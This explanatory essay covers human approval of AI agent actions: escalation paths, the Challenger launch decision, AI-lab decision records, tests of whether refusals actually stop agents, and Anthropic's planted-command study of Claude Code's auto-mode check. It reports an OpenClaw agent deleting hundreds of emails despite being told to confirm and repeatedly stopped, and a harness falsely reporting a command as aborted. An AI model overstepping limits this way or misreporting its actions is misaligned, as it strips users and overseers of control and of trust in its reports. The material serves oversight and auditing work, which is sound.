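An approver with full authority to refuse may still want an option other than yes or no. The invoice behind the $48,000 payment is probably genuine, so rejecting it seems excessive, but the approver wants someone to phone the supplier first. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", approving may seem more reasonable.

An approver could have seven options besides yes.

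| Option | With the $48,000 payment | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The payment does not go out | Whether the agent may ask again, and on what new evidence |
| Narrow the scope | The approver releases the fifty-nine invoices with familiar accounts and leaves this one out | Which items the approval covered |
| Edit | The approver puts the old account number back | Both versions, and who approved the edited one |
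| Ask for more information | A colleague calls the supplier on the number already on file | The question, the answer and who gave it |
| Defer | The payment waits until Thursday | When it comes back, and to whom |
| Escalate | The finance director decides | The recipient, the deadline and whether the payment waits |
| Stop the whole run | The agent pays nobody until someone restarts it | What had already gone out, and who may restart it |

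For each option, the record should also show that it was available to the approver on the screen they used, because a manual may describe a choice that the software lacks. The record should include the consequences the approver could expect. For example, deferring until Thursday might do no harm, or it might lead to a late fee and the loss of a delivery the factory needs. The deadline should be recorded too, since an approver with ten minutes left cannot wait for a supplier to call back.

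If an approver edits a proposed action, a signature on the original version does not cover the edited one. An approver who enters the account number for a payment has helped propose that payment, so someone else should approve it. Stopping a run can also do harm if the agent is halfway through a database change and leaves half the records in the old format.

### What silence does

Suppose the request arrives at six on a Friday evening and expires at seven, and the approver has gone home. Under one setting the software pays at seven, and under another it cancels the request. Which is better depends on what each mistake costs. Paying by default is the cheaper rule only if

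p × L < (1 − p) × D

where *p* is the share of unanswered requests that are fraudulent, *L* is the loss from paying one of those, and *D* is the cost of delaying a genuine payment. If *L* is $48,000 and *D* is a $200 late fee, *p* has to be below 200 ÷ 48,200, or about one in 240. Few companies know their *p*. A thief who learns about the timeout can raise it by sending requests on Friday evenings, and approvers may leave a request unanswered precisely because something about it bothers them.

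An agent can sensibly act without a reply from the approver when waiting could do more harm than acting unnecessarily. If an agent asks to shut down an overheating pump, for example, waiting may destroy the pump, while an unnecessary shutdown loses an hour's work.

Whether a timeout rule releases or cancels a request, the log should not attribute the result to the approver. A released request should be logged as "No answer by 19:00; released under rule 8, adopted by the finance director", because "approved" would be false. A cancelled request also needs its own label, because "rejected" suggests that somebody found a fault. A company can also have the timeout send the request to a second person and hold the payment in the meantime, which takes more staff time but leaves the decision with a human.

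### Who has to give reasons

Many forms require a comment for refusals but not for approvals. This is understandable, because the requester needs to know what to fix. But refusing then takes two minutes while approving takes a second, which gives a tired approver with a mild doubt a reason to approve the payment. The archive also ends up with an explanation for every refused payment but none for the approved ones.

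Requiring reasons for both approvals and refusals removes the difference in effort between them, but an approver who spends two minutes explaining each of three hundred requests a day needs ten hours for the explanations alone. It makes more sense to require reasons for both answers only on the few requests that carry real risk, such as a first payment to a new account. For the rest, the approver could hold the payment with one click and explain the refusal afterwards.

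### What makes an escalation path real

An escalation path is a named route by which an approver can pass a decision or an objection to someone with more authority. Companies can easily write one into a policy. It works only if the policy settles five matters:

- **Recipient.** The objection goes to a named person who can decide, with a named deputy. A shared mailbox does not qualify, and neither does the manager whose instruction the approver is questioning.
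- **Response time.** The recipient has, say, four hours, after which the objection goes to the next person.
- **Hold.** The action waits in the meantime. If the payment leaves at five and the director reads the message at six, the approver has sent a complaint about a finished payment.
- **Written answer.** The recipient accepts or overrules the objection and gives a reason that the objector can read.
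- **Protection.** Nobody may punish the objector for having raised it.

Managers are likely to resist the hold most, because it lets a junior clerk delay a payment the clerk has no authority to stop. A time limit can restrict that power. For instance, the clerk's objection might hold the payment for one working day, and only the director could extend the hold.

### The night before the Challenger launch

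On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. NASA launched, and the shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people aboard. Later that year the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the decision from testimony.

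NASA approved launches through four levels. Contractors at Level IV certified their equipment in writing to project managers at Level III. The project managers for the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was above them at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, was at the top at Level I.

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, seals in the booster joints that harden in the cold. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53 degrees. After a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Marshall's Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not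 to take the matter to Level II.

A second conference began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees, and Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programmes, said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. At eleven o'clock Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Hardy asked for this in writing, and Kilminster faxed a signed page.

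The signed page went higher up the management chain than the objections did. Around 11:30, Reinartz and the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, telephoned Aldrich about the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, which he regarded as a Level III issue already resolved at his own level. At five in the morning, the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it, and Lucas saw the fax. He was outside the launch decision chain and did not tell anyone in it. Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center.

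NASA had an escalation path. That afternoon its managers had asked everyone on the launch team to call if problems arose, and the programme's rules required staff to report critical problems to Level II. But to reach Aldrich, the engineers had to go through Reinartz and Mulloy, whom they had failed to persuade. The countdown continued while they argued. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the conference ended. He was told that it was not his concern and that his points would be passed on "in advisory capacity".

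Before the second conference closed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation, and nobody spoke. A log entry reading "no dissent" would have been accurate but misleading. Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him on the final decision. He thought managers were entitled to overrule an engineer, so he saw no point in doing more once he had given his view. Asking Boisjoly and Thompson by name would have produced a better record than putting a general question to everyone on the call.

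The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, because seals had survived cold before. An approval form that requires a justification only for refusals puts a smaller version of the same burden on anyone who wants to refuse.

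A separate objection the next morning failed because it was unclear. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The president of its space transportation division wanted NASA to know that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe, but its representative at the meeting said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich did not take this as a refusal. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and also criticised NASA's response to it, but concluded that ice had not caused the accident. An approval record needs a fixed choice, such as "approve" or "refuse", beside any free text, because a comment like "I have concerns about this account" leaves the agent, and later the auditor, to guess whether the approver refused.

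The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts. That judgement rests partly on what officials said after seven people had died, when few would have said they would still have launched. Witnesses also disagreed about the pressure on Thiokol. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider, and Hardy said nobody had stopped anyone from speaking, but the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Whichever account is right, the finding most relevant to records is that the people who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended in writing against launching, or that its engineers still objected after the managers changed their position.

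Hill calls this kind of loss *qualification attrition*, in which assumptions, uncertainties and dissent weaken or disappear as an analysis is passed along. It can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves a recommendation that has lost its conditions. Hill distinguishes this from shortening, because a long report can bury a decisive doubt that a one-page summary keeps. The theory is conceptual and Hill has not tested it, but it fits the shuttle flight's readiness reviews, which ran to several inches of paper and did not mention the O-ring problem. The simplest protection in an approval record is to attach the objection, in the objector's words, to whatever the next person signs.

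### A legal duty to describe alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to do something like this since 1970. The Act, codified beside the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, requires an agency to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal, including the harm that might follow from taking no action. The statement and the comments of other expert agencies must then accompany the proposal through the agency's review. A comparable rule at NASA would have put the engineers' objections in front of Aldrich and Moore.

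The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirms that the Act still obliges agencies to "study, develop, and describe" feasible alternatives. The detailed rules for doing so, however, are gone. The council, an advisory body in the White House, had issued them as binding regulations in 1978 under a presidential order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the council withdrew the regulations the following month through an interim rule, making the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

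Each agency now sets its own detailed procedures, and the departments of energy, defence, transportation and others issued new ones in mid-2025. The council published guidance and a template that September, but neither is binding, according to the National Law Review's *CEQ Issues NEPA Implementation Guidance for Federal Agencies* (2025). Courts will probably examine the choice of alternatives less closely than before, because the Supreme Court told them in May 2025 to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions in these reviews.

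More changes may follow, because on 1 December 2026 the House of Representatives sent President Trump a bill that would impose one-year and two-year deadlines on environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The wording on alternatives quoted here predates that bill.

NEPA applies to federal agencies, not to a company's supplier payments, but two of its ideas would improve an approval record. The first is to include the no-action alternative. An approver who can see that holding the $48,000 for two days would cost a $200 fee has a far easier decision than one who fears that a delay would anger the supplier and idle the factory. The second is to match the level of detail to the significance of the action. Agencies can exempt categories of action that normally have no significant effect, and a company could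 likewise skip the list of alternatives for its monthly electricity bill.

NEPA's weak point is that the agency proposing a project also defines its purpose, and a narrow definition can rule out the alternatives. The same can happen when a company approves a payment. If the company defines the purpose as "pay this invoice into the new account today", no alternative qualifies, whereas "settle what we owe this supplier" would allow someone to phone the supplier first and check the account details. NEPA also allows an agency to reject a less harmful option after describing it.

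### A decision record for AI laboratories

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a decision record for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. It would cover decisions such as releasing a model or letting agents run outside a test environment, as well as earlier choices that shape them, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The laboratory would write the record before acting on the decision, in five stages:

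1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
3. who decided;
4. whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision;
5. what happened afterwards.

The second stage has the strictest conditions. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead, and the record must show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Anyone who overrides a warning must give a written reason, which reverses the burden Lund described. As an example of how to protect the challenger, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the "andon cord" on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished.

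The record would have a full version and a public summary. An independent supervisor, working inside the laboratory but paid from a common fund, would read the full version. The summary would show that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened, and would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning. The challengers' names would stay with the supervisor so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it, though in a team of four, colleagues will often guess who objected. The laboratory could withhold other details for a stated reason and a stated period, but could not hide that the record existed.

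The supervisor would also receive escalated concerns. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short, published list, including releasing a model above a set level of capability.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an unused and untested stop authority "is a claim, not a fact". They expect a laboratory to name the decision owner, give a date and include a number that others can check. The laboratory must also show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.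 A company could test its own escalation path by raising an objection at four o'clock on a Friday, with an outsider watching, and checking whether the named director replies and the payment is held.

They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may mean either that the supervisor is alert or that earlier checks are poor. They consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

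Their paper also distinguishes *answerability*, the duty to explain a decision, from *accountability*, which exists only if the explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction, compensation, institutional change or a penalty. Hill's milder use of "accountability", for a duty to explain oneself, is closer to answerability. If an approver explains in full why they paid the $48,000, and the company files the explanation without adding account numbers to the approval screen, the approver has answered for the decision but the explanation has changed nothing.

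After a serious failure, reviewers would judge how people made the decision rather than how it turned out. They would check whether those people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. If reviewers judged the outcome instead, approvers would learn to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

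Nobody has tried the scheme as a whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it largely with fifty older institutions, such as juries and quarantine, that they chose as illustrations. Three of them disclose that they build tools for this kind of decision review. They want laboratories to start publishing before any supervisor exists, so the full copy would presumably stay with the company whose decisions it describes. A contract could create the supervisor, but they concede that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, and they conclude that lasting oversight will need legislation.

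### Alternatives written to fit the choice

A list of alternatives can be written to justify a decision already made. A manager who has decided to release a model can list "delay by six months" and "cancel the project", dismiss each in a sentence, and file a record that looks like deliberation. An AI system can write a dozen such options in seconds. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own scheme, which arises when a laboratory records a genuine challenge after the decision, so that the record shows only that someone heard it.

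Recording when each entry was made, ideally with a timestamp that the company does not control, exposes a list added later but not one written beforehand for show. Thiokol's fax would have passed this test, since Kilminster sent it nearly twelve hours before the launch. But by Boisjoly's account, the managers drew up its supporting points after Mason had called for a management decision, without asking the engineers for their views.

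An investigator can learn more from the content of the list. If the record for the $48,000 payment lists cancelling the supplier's contract as an alternative but not telephoning the supplier, whoever wrote it was probably not looking for a better option. The investigator can also check the reasons given for dismissing each alternative, for example by reading the contract to see whether waiting would have breached it. Who proposed each alternative also matters, because one from the person who objected is less likely to be a decoy than one from the person who wanted the payment made.

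A record of alternatives doesn't show what the approver was thinking. Someone may list real alternatives, weigh them fairly and still choose what they wanted from the start, and their record will look the same as that of someone who convincingly pretended to weigh them. Even then, the list has some value because the director who receives it can choose another option.

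## Whether a refusal would have stopped the action

A $48,000 payment can still go out after an approver clicks "reject" and the log records "rejected" with a name and a time. The button and the log entry are usually part of the approval screen's software, while a different program sends the payment. That program may wait for an answer without checking whether it was an approval or a rejection.

The software may also act on a refusal too late. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the software that runs an AI model's tools. The testers pressed the stop keys during a thirty-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command continued and finished its work. A log built from that message would wrongly show that the command had been stopped.

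Sometimes an agent acts without waiting for an answer. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on her inbox. It deleted hundreds of her emails despite her repeated attempts to stop it remotely, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that she had to switch off her computer.

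### Refusal safety and authorization completeness

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, test approval steps against two requirements. *Refusal safety* means that no refused effect occurs after the decision, so a refused payment that goes out breaks this rule even if it comes back an hour later. *Authorization completeness* means that every action the approver has accepted finishes within a set limit, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold. If the approver releases fifty-nine invoices and refuses the sixtieth, the system must pay the fifty-nine and hold the last one.

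It is easy to prevent every refused action or to complete every approved one if the system doesn't have to do both. Deng and colleagues tested a baseline that never acted, which prevented all 100 refused actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A baseline that always acted completed all 100 approved actions but also carried out all 100 refused ones.

They run each situation twice with the same business state (such as a shop's customer and order records) and the same proposed action, answering "Approve" in one run and "Reject" in the other. They then check the result in the system's state, for example whether the database shows the order as cancelled, rather than relying on the agent's closing message or another AI model's opinion of it. When approved work is missing, they run the missing action on a separate copy to confirm that it was possible.

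For the supplier payment, an auditor would set up two identical copies of the system with the same invoice, then approve the payment in one and refuse it in the other. If money leaves only the copy with the approval, the refusal stopped the payment.

### What the paired runs found

Deng and colleagues gave three AI models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) 100 retail cases each, such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. In the 300 runs that ended in a refusal, no model carried out the refused action. The result was the same in 72 further refusals where the researchers added pressure, such as an urgent shipment or an earlier, broader consent in the conversation.

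The models completed 293 of the 300 approvals. In one of the seven failures, a model cancelled one order and then asked again about another that the user had already approved. In another, a model stopped to disclose a price difference and ask for confirmation, which may well have been right.

n8n is a tool for linking applications into automated workflows, and its users publish their workflows for others to copy. Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows with stand-ins for the outside services, so that they could see each request without sending it. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, 55 held back the protected step after "Reject" and four carried it out. The four failures came from the ordinary software around the models. Three of the workflows never checked the approver's answer. One of these sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social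 media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved". Changing the word to "Pending" fixed it. All four contained a human approval step, so they would have passed a checklist that covered only whether such a step existed.

CrewAI, a framework for building agents, had the opposite fault. It stopped all 672 refused actions but left 336 of 672 approved ones undone. After certain pauses in parallel work, it saved the approval but never put the approved step back in the queue. When the researchers repaired the scheduling code, CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in one reply.

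Leaving approved work unfinished is serious when the approved action is meant to stop something, though it may seem a minor fault beside a payment made despite a refusal. Deng and colleagues imagine a military officer who approves the cancellation of two strikes, after which the agent cancels one and asks again about the other.

These figures do not show how often companies' live systems ignore refusals. The researchers selected 100 workflows from an archive of 5,606, looking for approval paths they could interpret, and 41 dropped out during testing. A company might also correct a public template before using it. The retail cases deliberately concentrated on risky situations, and the CrewAI runs repeated only 37 distinct actions. But the four workflows prove that an approval gate can have no effect on the step it is supposed to protect. The fault is systematic, because a workflow that never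 reads the answer will ignore every rejection.

### Withdrawn and outdated approvals

Approvers sometimes withdraw an approval. Suppose the approver accepts the $48,000 payment at 14:32. The supplier calls at 14:40 to report that somebody has broken into its email, and the approver withdraws the approval at 14:41. If the payment still leaves at 17:00, the log contains a genuine approval, but the approver's later refusal had no effect.

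Deng and colleagues reproduced this failure with simulated banking tools in Agno, another agent framework. A user approved one transfer, then withdrew it and approved a different one. Agno still held the first approval as pending and made the old transfer before it processed the new message. In a second experiment, the user approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, and Agno made the transfer anyway. Both failures occurred in all four relevant runs with each of the three models.

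A withdrawal of consent can also fail when one agent delegates to another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the second agent may not learn that the user has revoked consent and may continue to act on the original approval.

An approval can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this a *stale approval*. In their example, a team has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10 when a manager receives a request to spend one more. While the manager is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. Approving the request would now take the team to 11, although the balance was correct when the software raised the request. The action's arguments have not changed, so a check that compares the approved arguments with the executed ones would not detect the problem.

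Peng and Wu measured how often approvals lost their basis in a scripted purchasing simulation, which used no AI model and had many workflows competing for the same budgets and stock. About 19 of 21 approvals per run lost their basis with Omnigent, an existing governance tool, and about 3 of 14 did with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Peng and Wu deliberately made the competition heavy, so an accounts department with little competition between workflows should expect far fewer approvals to lose their basis.

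### Checking at the point of action

The most direct remedy is to put the check in the program that carries out the action. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a small adapter that is the only component with the credential for the outside system. Before it acts, the adapter checks for an approval record that covers this exact action, the policy version in force and the path the workflow actually took. If it finds no valid record, it does nothing. An agent cannot bypass the approval step, because it can reach the outside system only through the adapter.

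The design fails if the agent can get the credential some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents can typically access the user's own login details when they run commands. They also assume that the adapter can be trusted. Their evidence comes from synthetic workflow plans and reconstructing 271,035 past cases, not from a system in use.

The adapter should also enforce single use and an expiry time, as Schrock's receipts do. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, an individual Internet-Draft (Saha, 2026), sets the same two limits and also requires the software to re-evaluate the action when work resumes, so an emergency stop engaged after the approval still blocks the payment.

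How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. Among approvals that were correct when the software issued them, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent were wrong eight simulation steps later, depending on the system. The researchers estimated a separate lifetime for each approval:

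lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

Suppose a company must keep $100,000 in an account that would hold $112,000 after the payment, and the balance has been falling by $3,000 an hour. The approval would last four hours, the time it would take to use up the $12,000 margin. Setting approval lifetimes this way cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. However, the approvals came from software rather than people, and the rule cannot account for a single large withdrawal that uses up the whole margin.

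Some changes should void an approval, however recent it is. The European Union's rules on authenticating electronic payments tie the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees, so moving money from one listed payee to another would not necessarily invalidate it.

Those rules address changes to the payment itself. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also ties the approval to the surrounding records. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorises the payment. The system compares what an action changed with what the approver accepted, where possible before the changes become permanent. In the paper's example, an approved update to an invoice triggers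 an unapproved notification, and the system undoes both. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it preserved every correct run and blocked every incorrect change the researchers introduced.

Rechecking can waste the approver's effort. When Peng and Wu tested pending approvals against competing requests, rechecking at the end invalidated every approval. Reserving the budget while the person decided kept them all valid, although it slowed unrelated work in the busiest tests. A payment to a new account still needs a recheck, because reserving the money does not ensure that the supplier's email is secure.

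### Recording a decision after which nothing happens

When a refusal works, the payment system has no payment to log, so its log of actions looks the same whether somebody refused the $48,000 payment, the request expired or nobody made a request.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes logging the decision instead. A decision exists whether or not a payment follows, so a refusal gets its own signed record with the same protection as an approval. Expired requests leave records too. The software also writes an entry when a request enters a state such as "on hold", without waiting for that state to end. If no later entry follows, a reader can tell that a named party put the payment on hold and has not reported a change, but not whether anyone is working on it.

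A signed refusal of a payment doesn't prove that the payment was stopped. Bradley B's draft therefore requires each record to disclose whether the system that made the decision also enforces it. If every payment must go through that system, the refusal record is good evidence that the payment wasn't made. If the system only advises, the payment service could have paid anyway, so an auditor also needs that service's records.

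The order of events matters for approvals. An approval at 14:32 and a payment at 14:30 may agree on every detail, which B calls *correspondence*, but this does not establish *precedence*, meaning that the decision came before the payment. One way to establish precedence is to have the decision generate an unpredictable single-use code that the payment service needs in order to pay. If the payment record contains that code, the payment must have come after the decision. The code also needs an expiry time. A company that has no proof of the order must state in its record that the record shows only correspondence.

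The draft is an individual submission from B's own company and has no formal status as a standard. B writes that very few systems keep a record of what they refused, but this is a practitioner's observation, not a survey finding. The draft also cannot help with an agent that never asks for permission, because there is then no decision to record.

### Rehearsing a refusal

A company whose approvers have never refused a payment has no refusals to examine. An auditor can create the missing evidence by rehearsing one on a copy of the system:

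1. Copy the software with its settings and permissions, and replace the bank with a stand-in that records every instruction it receives.
2. Submit a request like the $48,000 payment and approve it. The stand-in should receive the payment, since a broken copy that never pays anyone would otherwise pass the test.
3. Restore the starting state, submit the same request and refuse it. The stand-in should receive nothing, even after the timeouts and automatic retries have run.
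4. Repeat the refusal at awkward moments, such as after an approval or while the payment is being prepared.
5. Keep the results with the exact versions of the software, settings and AI model.

Timing faults may appear only occasionally, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends repeating a stop thirty times while an approval request is open. It also recommends ordering events by sequence number, because two events can share a timestamp.

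Tests that take less effort provide weaker evidence. Saha's protocol has a "dry run" mode, but the software is set not to act in that mode, so the absence of a payment is not evidence that the refusal worked. The auditor could also take the log of a finished task and mark the approved steps as blocked, as *MasDrift* (2026) does in one of its analyses, but this cannot show how the agent would have changed its plan. A live agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the $48,000 into two smaller payments or trying another tool, so the auditor should let it continue and watch what it does.

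The copy also has to be close to the real system in size. Yue had tested OpenClaw on a dummy inbox before using it on her own. She later explained that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. A payment agent that waits for approval when processing ten invoices may fail to wait when processing ten thousand.

The PCAOB's standard on internal control suggests how long a rehearsal remains useful. Under a method called benchmarking, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control may rely on that test in later years if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed. The auditor must also consider the data and parameters that the control depends on, and eventually repeat the test.

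This method suits an adapter that blocks payment without a valid record, but not an AI model that controls when approval is requested, because the same version of the model can behave differently when its inputs change. In either case, the auditor has to check that the versions stored with the $48,000 payment match those in the rehearsal. Small differences matter. In one n8n workflow, a single word determined whether the rejection branch recorded an approval.

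## What approval rates, review times and planted tests show

A working reject button doesn't protect anyone if approvers accept everything they are shown. A single record rarely reveals this habit, but with a year of records an auditor can see how often each approver refuses and how long they take to decide, and can compare these figures with results from tests in which the right answer is known.

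### Why an approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are dangerous. A careful approver refuses 9 of the 10 and 2 per cent of the safe ones, perhaps because an invoice number looks wrong. A careless approver reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent of all requests at random.

| | Careful approver | Random approver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 0.3 on average |
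| Safe requests refused, out of 990 | About 20 | About 30 |
| Requests approved, out of 1,000 | About 971 | About 970 |

Both approve about 97 per cent. The random approver has roughly a three-in-four chance of approving all ten dangerous requests (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

The general formula is:

approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c* − (1 − *d*) × *f*

where *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the approver catches, and *f* is the share of safe requests that they refuse. When 1 per cent of requests are dangerous, the difference between catching none and catching all of them changes the approval rate by a single percentage point. A new rule about invoice formatting could easily hide a change that small. An employer that owes job applicants a meaningful human review can't prove it with a low approval rate either, since the recruiter may be refusing at random.

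The refusals are more informative. About a third of the careful approver's refusals stopped something dangerous, compared with one in a hundred for the random approver. But a company can work this out only if it kept the refused requests and later learned which were dangerous. It also needs to know which approved requests were dangerous, and a successful fraud may stay hidden for months.

### Anthropic's planted test

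A planted test avoids this problem by placing among real requests one that the approver ought to refuse, and measuring whether they notice it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports such a test of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running most commands, and Anthropic wanted to know whether having an AI model review each action instead would be at least as safe.

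The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. So both caught 137 and both missed 110.

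Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught 6, so adding a tester behind the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. That is a catch rate of 5 per cent, well below the testers' usual rate. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many similar requests. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it placed the prompts at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may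 have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making the check the default, and it had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the files. An engineer whose own database was at stake might check more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually have a reason to be more careful than normal.

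Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused during the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. An earlier engineering account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give a false-alarm rate. The version of the check it describes wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. It missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

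In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An automated check still has to determine what the user's approval covers.

Outside the experiment, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the check. But an AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen for themselves between manual approval and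 the check, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In ordinary use, people rejected 3 per cent of single permission prompts but 39 per cent of plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do. So users do reject requests when there is more in them to consider. The 39 per cent does not measure dangers caught, since a user may reject a safe plan simply to try a different approach.

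The 3 per cent covers only the prompts that users still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Users who found the prompts pointless and switched them off no longer affect the approval rate.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Review times can also expose careless decisions if they are too short for careful reading. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

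Cigna's PxDx system checked whether each patient's test or treatment was on the list Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and proposed a denial if it was not. A doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took all the doctors together 100 hours. If each batch held fifty denials, the doctors clicked only about 6,000 times. A log with a separate line for every denial would look like 300,000 medical decisions, so a record of batch approvals has to show which decisions were approved with the same click.

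One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that the denials were correct.

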